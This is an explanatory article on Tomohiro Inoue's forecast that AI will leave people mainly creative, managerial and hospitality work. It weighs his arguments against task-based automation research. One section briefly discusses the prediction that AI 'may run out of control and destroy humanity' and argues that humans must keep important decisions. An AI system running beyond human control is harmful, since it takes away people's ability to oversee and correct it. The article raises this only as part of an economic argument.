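# Tomohiro Inoue on the jobs AI will leave to people: creativity, management and hospitality

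## What does Tomohiro Inoue say will be left for people to do?

Tomohiro Inoue, a macroeconomist at Komazawa University in Tokyo, has argued since the mid-2010s that AI and robots will eventually do most paid work, leaving people mainly creativity, management and hospitality (CMH). Inoue expects that only a small minority will hold these jobs and that everyone else will need an income that does not come from wages.

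Inoue studied computer science and worked at an IT company before moving to economics, and earned a doctorate at Waseda University in 2011. Inoue set out the argument in a 2016 book, *Jinkō chinō to keizai no mirai* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Economy"). Its subtitle translates as "The great employment collapse of 2030".

### Why a more general machine changes the argument

Specialised AI does only one or two tasks. A program that plays shogi (Japanese chess), for example, cannot tell a cat from a dog. General-purpose AI, often called AGI, can switch between many tasks, as a person can. Inoue (2025), in *なぜAI時代にディレクションワークが爆発的に増大するか？*, an article on the future of office work, defines it as AI that can do most tasks possible on a computer at least as well as the average specialist in each task. In 2026 slides for a government ministry, *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, Inoue defines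 it as AI that can do most of what an average worker can do on a computer.

Neither definition requires genius, though some researchers reserve the term for an AI that could make a Nobel-winning discovery. Inoue cares more about the range of an AI's abilities than their peak, because an employer can replace a person with anything that reaches ordinary professional quality. The definitions also don't cover physical tasks such as painting a wall or watering a plant. Those require what Inoue calls a general-purpose robot, a machine that can do most physical work about as well as a person.

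The distinction matters because of an old reply to worries about technological unemployment, meaning job loss caused by a new technology. The reply is that steam-powered looms destroyed the livelihoods of handloom weavers, but the damage was local and temporary, and AI will be no different. In *人工知能は未来の経済をどう変えるか？*, a set of slides for an AI conference, Inoue (2018) grants that technology has never raised unemployment in the long run and treats the idea of a fixed quantity of work in the world as a fallacy. But Inoue argues that unemployment fell back because displaced workers changed jobs, which they could do because people have general intelligence and the machines that displaced them did not.

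The 2026 slides present this as a sequence. Machines make farming more productive, demand for food stops growing, and workers move to industry. The same then happens in industry, and workers move to services. Inoue puts a question mark after services. A general-purpose AI could already be doing the next job by the time a displaced worker got there. Inoue told an audience in August 2016 that stimulating the economy might not help, because firms could meet the extra demand with AI and robots instead of hiring anyone.

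By Inoue's own definitions, software that can do everything on a computer will reach desk jobs before construction jobs, so displaced office workers will have somewhere to go for a while. Inoue acknowledges this in the 2025 article. Japan then had about 0.32 openings per applicant for general clerical work and about five per applicant for construction work, and Inoue wants higher wages and status for manual jobs so that people will move into them. Robots will come later because they need dexterity (a tomato is still hard to grip) and, more importantly for Inoue, because they cost money to buy, install and maintain, while software spreads cheaply. Inoue's argument that workers will have nowhere to go therefore applies to the whole labour market only once robots have reached manual jobs too.

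### Creativity, management and hospitality

The August 2016 audience was at a business event that the electronics company Hitachi sponsored. Hitachi's *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命*, a report of the lecture, gives the list with its examples:

- C, creativity: writing novels, making films, research and development, product planning.
- M, management: running companies, shops and factories.
- H, hospitality: care work, nursing, hotel work, massage.

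Inoue argues that creativity, management and hospitality all draw on human feelings and desires that a machine cannot fully share, and calls this limit the "wall of life". The three groups don't correspond to a level of prestige or pay, since they include both film directors and care workers but not accountants. They also span desk work and manual work, as much of the work in hospitality is physical.

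Inoue qualified this claim in the same lecture, saying that AI would compete for this work too. Inoue's example was the bartender, who serves drinks but also has to keep customers entertained. Inoue disagreed with the many people who assume that only a human can do the entertaining. A general-purpose AI that was not a copy of a human brain would never show quite the same hospitality as a person, but it could keep learning by imitation and might well overtake human bartenders in the level of service. Inoue expected a widening division between bartenders who lost to the machines and those who continued to beat them.

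Inoue's list does not promise nurses or hotel workers that their occupations are safe. Inoue's 2018 slides tell the audience to pay more attention to whether employment in an occupation falls than to whether the occupation disappears. Bartending, for example, could survive with a tenth of its bartenders. The interviews are easier to misread. The Nation's *AI will take over many jobs but there is room for humans* (2017), an English version of an interview with the Yomiuri newspaper, describes jobs involving the three qualities as "unlikely to disappear". But in the same interview, Inoue expects AI to take over many management jobs, with a person still making the final judgements.

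Inoue's list also varies a little with the setting. In a September 2018 lecture, which Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism summarised in *２０５０年研究会 ～未来デザインフォーラム～（第３回）講演要旨* (2018), Inoue described an economy in which machines make all the products directly and people work in research and development, production management and product planning. These jobs fall under creativity and management. Inoue had included hospitality earlier in the same lecture, but probably left it out here because the subject was now the production of goods, which involves little hospitality. Hospitality has the largest everyday workforce among Inoue's examples, so the number of jobs left depends considerably on whether it is counted.

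### A tenth of what?

Inoue gave a figure before the book came out, in an article in the magazine *Weekly Economist* of 6 October 2015. Its title translates as "Occupations that AI will take: in 30 years a tenth of the population will be able to work". In *【一流讀書人導讀】《2030年僱用大崩壞》*, a review of the Chinese edition of the book in a Taiwanese university newspaper, Chen (2018) reports that 90% of people will lose their chance of work, summarizing the book rather than quoting it.

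It is unclear how Inoue arrived at a tenth. The 2018 and 2026 slides both cite the magazine article next to the name of Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's study of which occupations computers could take over, but neither the slides nor Chen gives a calculation.

Inoue's formal model does not produce the number. Inoue presented it in the same year as the article, in *The Second Great Divergence* (2015), and it starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

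Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A the level of technology, K the stock of machines, L the amount of labour, and α a number between 0 and 1. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output. In Inoue's illustration, two machines and five workers make three cars, so four machines and ten workers make six. Adding only machines raises output by less each time, because there are too few workers to use them. Growth therefore settles at roughly the rate of technological improvement, which Inoue puts at about 2% a year at best.

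Now let AI and robots do everything that L did. The equation shrinks to

Y = A × K

and the shortage of workers no longer holds anything back. Machines build machines. If the economy invests a share s of its output, machines wear out at a rate δ, and technology improves at a constant rate g from a starting level A₀, the growth rate at time t is

s × A₀ × e^(gt) − δ + g

The first term gets bigger every year, so growth speeds up. Labour no longer appears in the equation, and Inoue concludes that the employment rate and workers' share of national income both approach 0%. The journal version, *第二の大分岐* (Inoue 2017), has the same result.

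The model gives zero, not a tenth. It assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, whereas the CMH claim is that it does not. The tenth must therefore come from outside the model, presumably from a judgement about how much creative, managerial and hospitality work people would keep. Without a published derivation, it is hard to treat the figure as more precise than "few".

The two versions of this rough guess suggest different denominators. The magazine title refers to a tenth of the *population*, which includes children and pensioners. In *人口減少下でのテクノロジー失業に関する諸問題*, an article on automation in a shrinking Japan, Nakashio cites a projected population fall of 6.23 million, or 4.9%, from 2015 to 2025. That implies a population of about 127 million in 2015, a tenth of which is about 12.7 million. Nakashio also reports that 63.39 million people, about half the population, were in work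 in March 2016. Inoue's title therefore implied that the share of the population in work would fall from about half to a tenth, leaving about a fifth as many people with jobs.

If Chen's 90% means nine out of ten *workers*, the result is about 6.3 million jobs, half as many as under the other reading. Both readings describe a catastrophe for employment as people now understand it, but the forecast is imprecise because its result can differ by a factor of two depending on how one reads a headline.

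Japan's shrinking population changes the figure again. The projection that Nakashio uses implies about 107 million people in 2040, so a tenth would then be nearer 11 million. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026) projects about 63 million people in work in 2040 if investment and industrial change go well, down from about 67 million in 2022, and attributes the decline to the falling population. The ministry expects a surplus of about 4.4 million clerical workers, so it agrees with Inoue about which jobs will come under pressure first, but it expects far more people to be in work overall than he does.

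Another difficulty is deciding what counts as having work. Inoue does not think a boom in creative jobs would solve the problem, because creative incomes are so unequal. In most occupations, most people earn something in the middle, but Inoue (2021) writes in *Why Basic Income Is Essential in the AI Era* that the largest group of comedians, musicians and online video makers earns 100,000 yen a year or less. Inoue doubts that jobs at that level amount to employment. Excluding them supports the forecast of a small working minority, perhaps more than it should, since a country full of people making films and songs with AI could still be counted as having very few workers.

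### The dates, and the case for a basic income

Inoue's date for the arrival of general-purpose AI has barely changed in ten years. The 2016 lecture put it around 2030, and the 2026 slides still give "around 2030", now with a question mark. Inoue's confidence has varied more. In the 2017 interview, Inoue had only a gut feeling that by 2030 an AI would be able to imitate various human behaviours clumsily, and thought it would struggle to surpass people in every area. By 2025, Inoue noted that other people's forecasts had converged on 2027 and that nobody could rule that year out any more, but advised readers not to accept such predictions uncritically.

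The collapse in employment comes later, since firms take time to adopt what engineers have built. Thirty years from the magazine article is 2045, and Chen gives the same year for when machines have replaced most work. Inoue's reasoning about logistics in his 2021 article shows how one could arrive at that date. Driverless lorries and robots that pick goods off warehouse shelves might all be ready by 2030. If they take about 15 years to spread, the industry would be almost fully automatic around 2045, with a few people left watching monitors for trouble.

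In the 2026 slides, Inoue writes that by 2050 a very small part of the population will be doing CMH work, and most people's lives will centre on hobbies, housework, child-rearing or play. That date is five years later than in the earlier forecast, but the change probably means little, because the title of the talk was about work in 2050. It is more interesting that Inoue gives no percentage for 2050, while still citing the old article whose title gives the figure as a tenth.

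This is why Inoue supports a basic income, paid to every individual regardless of earnings or work. Inoue usually suggests starting at 70,000 yen a month. Existing public assistance has to separate people who deserve help from people who do not, and Inoue expects that process to fail once a large part of the country qualifies.

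## Why does Inoue think these three kinds of work stay human?

Between 2016 and 2026, Inoue gave several reasons why AI would leave some creative, managerial and hospitality work to people. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and they don't all apply to the same jobs.

### The wall of life

In 2016 Inoue expected researchers to build general-purpose AI by one of two methods, both based on the brain. Whole-brain emulation means copying an entire brain, with its roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, into software. In whole-brain architecture, the less ambitious method, engineers write a learning program to imitate what each major part of the brain does, such as the neocortex or the hippocampus, and then join the programs together.

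Inoue thought the architecture would come first, around 2030. Inoue's 2018 slides put emulation at about 2120, and in 2025 Inoue still described the 22nd century as the leading forecast. So for about ninety years the most capable AI would be an imitation. Inoue argues that an imitation cannot get past the wall of life, because anything less than a full copy of the brain will lack some human feelings and sensations.

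Inoue expected AI to develop by joining up imitations of brain parts, but chatbots such as ChatGPT were not made that way. The argument still applies because its only premise about AI is that it isn't a full copy of the brain. In the 2025 article Inoue restates it for current systems, whose artificial neural networks resemble the nervous system in their details but not as a whole. However, the same reasoning covers anything short of a full copy, so it is hard to use it to predict what a particular system will be unable to do.

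Inoue claims that AI won't feel what people feel, and that it will therefore be worse at certain jobs. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a machine doesn't have to feel boredom to notice that a customer is bored. Inoue partly concedes this with the example of a bartender, whom a machine might surpass by imitation alone.

Koichi Takahashi, an AI researcher at the Japanese institute Riken, spoke at the same 2016 event and was more optimistic about imitation. According to Hitachi's report of the event, he described an AI with the same system of values as the human mind as a powerful commercial weapon, because robots could then find a place in human groups. He admitted that nobody had proved the approach would work. The brain divides into modules on a large scale, but much less clearly on a small one. If Takahashi is right, better imitation will keep narrowing the gap between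 AI and people, and Inoue gives no reason to think customers would care about the small difference that remained.

By 2026 Inoue had divided what AI lacks into will, experience and value judgement. The 2026 slides give two explanations for the lack. One is that AI is not a copy of the brain's neurons and connections. The other is that people want, experience and judge things with the whole body, not just the brain. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because if the body matters, a brain copied into a computer would lack human experience too, and emulation would not get AI past the wall in 2120 or at any other date. This makes no difference to jobs in 2050, but it leaves some doubt about what AI is supposed to lack.

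### Latent sensibility

Inoue also has a more specific argument about novelty, which is easier to test. In an early form, recorded in the land ministry's summary of the September 2018 lecture, Inoue said that the more novel a product is, the less able AI is to judge whether it will sell, whereas people can judge to some extent from their own sensations and desires. Inoue also said in the lecture that jobs requiring understanding would tend to stay human because AI struggled to think in language and grasp abstract concepts. That reason has not lasted. By 2025 Inoue was writing that ChatGPT answered a wide range of economics questions more accurately than the average economist.

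Inoue later developed the point about sensations and desires. The 2018 slides had already split a flash of inspiration into combining things and evaluating the combination by feel. A computer can combine things, but Inoue doubts that it can do the evaluation.

The 2025 article illustrates this with a world in which Impressionism has never existed. Inoue thinks an AI that had studied every earlier painting would struggle to see the appeal of the first Impressionist picture, because AI has access only to what people have already expressed, and no one has yet expressed a liking for such pictures. A painter can look at the canvas and find out whether it appeals. Inoue calls likes and discomforts that no data yet records "latent sensibility", and describes art as partly a matter of uncovering them.

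Inoue's commercial example is the back-scratcher. The 2026 slides take its invention step by step:

1. Experience: someone's back itches where they can't reach it.
2. Value judgement: this is unpleasant.
3. Will: they decide to make a tool for scratching it.
4. Experience: they try out a prototype.
5. Value judgement: the itch is still there, so the tool isn't good enough.

The inventor can then repeat the process with a better design. An AI could draw up the design and perhaps manufacture the tool, but it has no itch to start from and cannot feel whether the itch has gone. Inoue accepts that with enough data an AI can imitate will, describe "experiences" and produce "value judgements", but denies that it can make a new judgement of a human kind, and therefore that it can create a truly original product.

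Inoue is right that the information has to come from people at some point, but it is much less clear that anyone has to be paid for it. A company could have an AI design a thousand back-scratchers, send prototypes to people with itchy backs and read their reviews, which customers already write for free. Inoue also acknowledges that an AI could learn about the itch from internet posts or from a person who mentioned it, and nobody needs to be employed to do either.

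Another problem with the Impressionism example is that having a human brain didn't stop several Parisian critics from ridiculing the first Impressionist exhibition in 1874. Consulting your own brain tells you what one person likes, but to find out what a large public will like, painters and companies have to show people the work and wait for a reaction. An AI could do that too.

Inoue could reasonably reply that almost all possible products are useless, and that someone who feels the need themselves can rule out most of them immediately. That judgment is worth paying for when trials are slow or expensive, since nobody can make a thousand feature films or open a thousand hotels to see which one people like. So the argument does support some paid creative work, especially on large projects.

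This argument doesn't account for much human work, however. Once the public likes Impressionism, that taste is in the data, and an AI can produce unlimited Impressionist pictures. One inventor's discovery can also supply the whole market for back-scratchers. This fits Inoue's forecast that few people will have such jobs. The argument also applies mainly to creativity. It gives little reason to think nursing will stay human, since most patients can say where it hurts.

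### If AI is dangerous, someone has to stay in charge

In the 2026 slides, Inoue also argues that two common predictions about highly intelligent AI contradict each other. One is that it "may run out of control and destroy humanity", and the other is that "all human jobs will disappear" (both translated). Inoue reasons that as long as AI might run out of control, people must keep making the important decisions, and making those decisions is work.

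This argument doesn't quite work logically. The first prediction is about what might happen and the second about what will, and both could be true if people gave up decisions they should have kept. To get a contradiction, Inoue has to assume that people will respond sensibly to the danger.

These kinds of work might not stay human, because a company that is losing customers to a faster rival has a strong incentive to let AI approve its loans or set its prices. The company keeps the savings, while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe. Governments could require a human decision-maker by law, but the jobs would then depend on the law staying in force.

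Even if everyone behaved sensibly, the number of jobs could be tiny. In the same slides, Inoue breaks recruitment into eight steps, from writing the advertisement to sending the offer, and leaves people to instruct the AI, check the overall process and make the final judgement. Inoue considers even face-to-face conversation with candidates optional. One manager could presumably do all this for a company that once had a personnel department. Inoue also suggests that the first "one-person unicorn", a company worth a billion dollars with a single human worker, will appear between 2026 and 2028. That one worker would make every important decision, as the control argument requires.

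The argument does have an advantage over the wall of life and latent sensibility, because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. A more capable AI is potentially more dangerous, so the case for human control gets stronger as AI improves, at least until someone finds a way to make it reliably safe. But the argument only supports keeping management human, since most people don't see a massage robot, for example, as an existential threat.

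### Why a robot hairdresser is hard to build

For hospitality, Inoue can also point to the difficulty of building robots. Inoue's example is hairdressing, with five reasons why it is hard to automate:

- Variety: people's heads have different shapes.
- Precision: the robot has to cut hair to the millimetre.
- Irreversibility: nobody can put the hair back.
- Unclear standards: it is difficult to define a good hairstyle.
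- Accidents: the robot might injure someone.

The example contrasts with Frey and Osborne's study, which, according to Hitachi's report of the 2016 lecture, put barbers among the workers whom machines could replace. Inoue warned at the lecture that the study covered only what was technically possible, and that employers would also compare the price of a machine with the wage.

None of these five difficulties has much to do with hospitality. Most of them would apply equally to a robot that sheared sheep. The unclear standard is a partial exception. Clients often can't describe the haircut they want, which makes latent sensibility relevant again, but an AI could show them pictures of themselves with different haircuts before cutting. That would also make the irreversibility less of a problem.

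Inoue expects better robots, which would remove the other obstacles. In the 2026 slides, Inoue suggests that general-purpose robots will arrive in the 2030s and gives a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. In Inoue's account, physical difficulty therefore delays the loss of these jobs but does not prevent it.

In the 2018 lecture, Inoue said that general-purpose AI might lead to robots that could do all care work, but he still expected hospitality work to remain. The two statements are compatible only if people will pay for human care even when a robot can do everything a carer does.

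This is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Suppose a robot cut hair as well as the best stylist in town, at half the price. Some clients would switch, but others would stay because they liked the stylist's company, and only those who stayed would give human hairdressers lasting work. Knowing the five difficulties doesn't help estimate how many such clients there would be.

### Jobs that could survive a fully capable AI

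The economist Daniel Susskind starts from the opposite assumption to Inoue's, that machines can do every economically useful task more productively than people, and asks what paid work would remain. He identifies three limits on automation: comparative advantage, a preference for human work, and moral objections to leaving a task to a machine.

Comparative advantage comes from the theory of international trade. Suppose that in an hour an AI-controlled robot can draft 100 contracts or give 10 massages, and a person can draft one contract or give two massages. The robot is better at both. But for each massage, the robot gives up drafting 10 contracts, while the person gives up only half a contract. As long as robots are scarce, it makes sense for them to draft contracts and for people to give massages.

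In the same example, the robot's price limits the person's wage. Two massages from the robot cost a fifth of an hour of robot time, and clients who don't mind who gives the massage won't pay a person more than that. If robot time costs $10 an hour, the person earns at most $2 for the two massages. In Inoue's growth model machines build more machines, so robot time could become very cheap. Susskind accepts that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. Comparative advantage also doesn't single out creativity, management or hospitality, since the tasks left to people could be anything.

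A preference for human work better supports Inoue's list. Susskind distinguishes the outcome of a task from the process, and argues that people sometimes pay for the process. In chess, for example, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no human player can now compete with the best programs, yet the game has become more popular. Spectators want to see what a person can do. People may value a painting or a hand-tailored suit partly for a similar reason.

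In hospitality, people want empathy. Susskind separates understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them. Machines are already good at understanding feelings, in some cases better than people, but Susskind sees no progress on sharing them. A dying patient may want a person who shares some of their distress, which skilful treatment cannot replace.

This is a much better use of the wall of life than Inoue's. Inoue argues that AI cannot fully share human feelings and so cannot fully do the work, but then has to admit that it might do the work better. On Susskind's account, a machine can do every measurable part of the job better and still lose customers because they want a person. Some of these preferences might survive even whole-brain emulation, if an audience cared that a living person had painted the picture.

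Preferences can change, though, and few people would insist on a human at any price. Susskind gives the example of automated checkouts, which replaced friendly cashiers because most shoppers mainly wanted to pay and leave. Some of what Inoue calls hospitality may turn out to be similar, since a guest who wants a room key at midnight probably doesn't much mind whether a person hands it over.

Susskind's moral limit covers tasks that people believe a human *ought* to do, such as sentencing a criminal or deciding to fire a weapon. It resembles Inoue's control argument, but the reasons can differ. Inoue wants people in charge because AI might do something terrible, a concern that weakens if AI becomes safer and makes better decisions than people. Someone who thinks only a human can be responsible for a prison sentence has no reason to change their mind when the software improves. The moral limit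 is therefore a firmer basis for some management jobs, where employees or the public want a person who can answer for a decision, although a large organisation may need only one such person.

Hospitality is different because one carer can keep only a limited number of people company. If people strongly prefer human care and can afford it, there could be many of these jobs. That would make Inoue's list more convincing, but it would also make it harder to believe that only a small minority will be working.

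## How does the view compare with research that breaks jobs into tasks?

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which of them a machine could do. In 2003 David Autor and two colleagues used this approach to explain how computers had changed employment. Computers replaced people in routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as rules, and made people more productive at mental work without fixed rules. For example, a law firm's computer could file and retrieve documents, but a lawyer still had to argue the case.

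Inoue's forecast about CMH work applies similar reasoning to much more capable machines. The best-known study of this kind is Frey and Osborne's.

### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

By 2013 machine learning could handle some tasks that nobody knew how to write rules for, such as spotting fraud. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, therefore asked what still stood in engineers' way, and identified three bottlenecks:

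- Creative intelligence: producing ideas that are both new and valuable.
- Social intelligence: negotiating, persuading and caring for people.
- Perception and manipulation: recognising and handling objects, especially irregular ones in cluttered places.

Frey and Osborne then worked with machine-learning researchers to label the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and otherwise a 0. They also took nine ratings of every occupation from O\*NET, a US government database, including ratings for originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. An algorithm learned how the ratings related to the labels, gave each of 702 occupations a score f, and turned the score into a probability of automation:

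P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. About 47% of US workers were in occupations with a probability above 70%, and 33% were in occupations below 30%. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do the high-risk jobs within "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost.

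The researchers tested the algorithm by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. It did this well, so the labels were consistent with the ratings, but they could still have been consistently wrong. Some results are also strange. The algorithm gave barbers an 80% probability of automation and hairdressers 11%. It gave waiters 94%, although the researchers had labelled their job as impossible to automate fully.

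The scores for jobs like those on Inoue's list are as follows:

| Inoue's group | Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Producers and directors | 2.2% |
| Creativity | Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Management | Chief executives | 1.5% |
| Management | Factory production managers | 3% |
| Management | Supervisors of shop staff | 28% |
| Hospitality | Registered nurses | 0.9% |
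| Hospitality | Massage therapists | 54% |
| Hospitality | Personal care aides | 74% |
| Hospitality | Bartenders | 77% |
| Hospitality | Hotel desk clerks | 94% |

Creativity and management match Inoue's list well, and the reasoning about creativity is similar. Frey and Osborne thought a computer could easily produce novelty, but that it was hard to state what people value clearly enough to program it. Machine learning has since let programmers avoid much of that problem, because a model can learn people's tastes from examples without anyone stating them. This development weakens Inoue's argument about latent sensibility less, because his argument concerns tastes that no data yet records.

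Inoue's hospitality category doesn't match Frey and Osborne's results well. He puts nursing and hotel work in the same group, but nurses are among the safest workers in the table and hotel desk clerks are the least safe. Frey and Osborne scored the social skill that a job requires, which is low for checking in a guest, and did not ask whether the guest would prefer a person.

The third bottleneck, perception and manipulation, has no counterpart in CMH, because Inoue expects robots to overcome it. Frey and Osborne also expected machines to overcome it, gradually and before the other two. They differ from Inoue more over how much work was safe for the time being. Their low-risk group had about 46 million American workers, including lawyers, surgeons and primary school teachers. But they were looking only ten or twenty years ahead, so this doesn't contradict a forecast that few jobs will be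 left by 2050.

### Why the estimates range from 49% to about 10%

Frey and Osborne repeated the exercise for Japan with the Nomura Research Institute, a consultancy. Nomura's *日本の労働人口の 49％が人工知能やロボット等で代替可能に* (2015) covered 601 occupations and reported that about 49% of Japanese workers were in jobs that machines could technically do in 10 to 20 years. Fujinuma explains in *Improving the productivity of the service industry* that Nomura counted an occupation if computers had at least a 66% chance of being able to do all of a worker's tasks, and that it ignored the cost of the machines. David used a similar method in *Computer technology and probable job destructions in Japan* (2015) and estimated the share at about 55%.

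Japanese newspapers tended to report the 49% as a forecast of job losses, but Nomura's researchers were mainly worried about a shortage of workers. In a later presentation, Nomura said that automation could rescue "only" 49% of the workforce. In Nomura's *The individuality and human resource diversity required in the age of AI*, Etona Ueda, who worked on the study, predicts that creative work, communication and tasks that aren't in a manual will still need people. This is close to Inoue's list, but Ueda expects such work to keep most people busy.

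The main objection to these estimates is that people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day, while another also chases late payers and trains new staff, but Frey and Osborne's method gives both the same score. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, accounted for these differences and found that only 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), the same economists found that accounting for the variety of tasks within occupations, with everything else held constant, reduced the automatable share of US jobs from 38% to 9%.

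Other researchers have ended up in between. IZA World of Labor (2018) describes an OECD estimate that 14% of jobs in 32 countries were highly automatable and another 32% had a 50% to 70% risk of automation. Japan was among the more automatable countries. Iwamoto (2020), in *AIが日本の雇用に与える影響の将来予測と政策提言*, calls Frey and Osborne's 47% one of the most extreme results in the literature, but reports that Japan had far more routine work left than the United States. Iwamoto's tentative explanation is that Japanese companies had less reason to buy software because they had plenty of cheap part-time and temporary workers, who earned about 1,080 yen an hour in 2017, compared with about 1,940 for regular staff.

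The lower estimates are more convincing as measures of how many jobs a machine could take over almost entirely, but they are much less reassuring about employment. If software can do half of every bookkeeper's work, no bookkeeper's job is fully automatable, yet their employer may need only half as many bookkeepers.

### Inoue's shop clerk

Inoue makes the same point in slides from 2026, dividing a shop clerk's job into working the checkout, looking for gaps on the shelves and checking deliveries. A shop can automate each task separately, so Inoue asks how far employment falls in each occupation. Suppose a shop has ten clerks who spend 60% of their time at the checkout. If self-checkouts take over all of that work, the shop needs only four clerks to do the rest, so six lose their jobs even though the occupation survives.

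This assumes that the shop finds no other work for the clerks. Kishi, another Nomura researcher, used almost the same example when speaking to Recruit's higher-education research institute (2018), but expected supermarket staff to spend the time saved advising customers. Who is right depends on whether customers will pay for the advice. A wine shop might keep all ten clerks to give it, but few people want advice on everyday groceries such as milk.

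Some evidence from recruitment departments supports Kishi's view. Yamamoto (2019), in *ＡＩと雇用（下）*, interviewed Japanese companies that were early users of AI. Some had software that read and scored graduates' application forms, but they didn't cut their recruitment staff, who spent more time on difficult cases and on meeting candidates. However, reading and scoring forms is only one of Inoue's eight steps of recruitment, and AI agents that did nearly all of the steps would leave the staff much less other work to move to.

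Inoue thinks there is little difference between technology that replaces workers and technology that assists them, a distinction many economists make. A self-checkout replaces a cashier, while an AI that makes PowerPoint slides assists an office worker. But if the office had employed someone just to make slides, the AI would have replaced that person. In both cases the company gets more output from each worker, and Inoue describes higher productivity and lower employment as two aspects of the same change.

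Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson take the opposite view in a February 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution. *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), a post about the paper on the blog Conversable Economist, describes their case for "pro-worker" AI that makes human skill more valuable. The blogger gives the personal example of checking cited articles for work. When the internet made looking up an article much faster than walking to the library, the blogger checked many more of them.

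Inoue is right that the label "assisting" doesn't protect anyone's job. But assistance can affect pay, since a tool makes experts more valuable only if it takes an expert to use it well. The number of jobs depends on whether people want more of the output, as the blogger did.

### What happens when work gets cheaper

Inoue uses the price elasticity of demand to deal with this question. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose AI doubles the output of each worker and the price falls by half. Demand is then 2^e times as large as before, and because each worker produces twice as much, the number of workers changes by a factor of

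2^e / 2 = 2^(e−1)

For an industry that starts with 100 workers, the results are:

| Elasticity | Demand after the price halves | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 71 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 141 |

Inoue expects luxuries to have a high elasticity and necessities a low one. If prices halved, people wouldn't eat twice as much rice, but they might take a lot more holidays.

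The example is a favourable case for workers because it assumes that the price falls by the same proportion as the labour needed per unit. If wages are half of the cost and the rest stays the same, doubling output per worker lowers the price by only a quarter. An industry with an elasticity of 1.5 then goes from 100 workers to 77 instead of 141, and it needs an elasticity of about 2.4 to avoid losing jobs. Some companies will also keep part of the saving as profit.

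But job losses in one industry don't have to raise unemployment. In the first row of the table, customers spend 29% less on the product and can spend the difference on other things. That creates work elsewhere if making those things requires people.

### New tasks

A list of what people will still do also leaves out tasks that don't exist yet. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish three effects of automation, which the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Japan* applies to AI: machines take over tasks, lower costs increase demand for the workers who are still needed, and the technology creates new tasks for people. Total employment could rise or fall. Miyamoto's *AI が進展すると人は仕事を失うのか* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from theories of unemployment. New technology puts old companies out of business, but it also raises the profits that companies expect from hiring,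 so they advertise more jobs.

So far AI has created few jobs directly. The OECD cites research finding that the number of workers with the skills to build and maintain AI grew by 63% between 2017 and 2019, but they were still less than 0.3% of all workers.

Inoue replies, as he does about displaced workers in general, that a general-purpose AI could learn the new tasks before people did. This is a good reply if the AI really is general. Latent sensibility might still give people an advantage in a task too new to have any data, but perhaps only for a few months.

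Inoue does expect AI to create one large category of human work, though it is less attractive than anything on the CMH list. The 2026 slides cite Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's estimate that by 2055 about 60% of the world's jobs could become some form of ghost work, the behind-the-scenes work that keeps AI systems running, such as sorting violent images from harmless ones. If that happened, most people would still be working, though often in insecure jobs. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Inoue's forecast that by 2050 only a very small part of the population will work.

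### Generative AI changed the ranking

Frey and Osborne found that better-paid and better-educated workers were safer. Research on generative AI has largely reversed that finding. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it took by at least half without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that about 19% had at least half exposed. On their broadest measure, which included software that companies might build around the models, every task that writers and authors do was exposed, although Frey and Osborne had listed writers among the safest workers ten years earlier.

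According to the International Labour Organization's 2025 index, one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed category, which consists mainly of clerical jobs. Nurses and care workers are much less exposed because so much of their work is physical. This supports Inoue's forecast that desk workers will come under pressure first, but not the idea that hospitality is special, since plumbers and roofers have low exposure too.

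A job's exposure to AI doesn't show whether AI will help the worker or replace them. Nitta (2024), in *生成 AIと協働あるいは代替関係にある就業者割合は共に 20％前後*, tried to separate the two cases for Japan and found about 20% of workers in each. The group that would work with AI included managers, lawyers, management consultants and software engineers, while the group that AI could replace included general clerks, paralegals and programmers.

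That puts management on the safer side, as Inoue does. But if Inoue is right about assisting and replacing, being in the first group offers little protection. The line between software engineers and programmers already looks doubtful, because coding agents can now plan, write and test whole programs. In slides from 2026, Inoue links such agents to a collapse in entry-level hiring in the United States and to fewer openings for mid-career programmers in Japan.

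### What has happened to managers so far

The Insider reported in 2026 that AI had not meaningfully raised unemployment in the United States or Europe, despite layoffs at technology companies. Companies attributed about 50,000 of the more than 150,000 American layoffs in October 2025 to AI, but MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) warns that it was too soon to know how many of them AI had caused.

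AI may reduce hiring before it leads to layoffs. In OECD case studies carried out in eight countries in 2022, 23% of companies said AI had reduced the number of jobs in the occupations it affected most. Most of these companies moved people to other work or waited for them to leave, and many slowed their hiring. Japan's custom of hiring people into a company rather than a particular job makes transfers easier. In finance and insurance, 12.9% of workers at Japanese companies using AI knew a colleague who had lost a job because of it, compared with 20.4% in the other countries surveyed.

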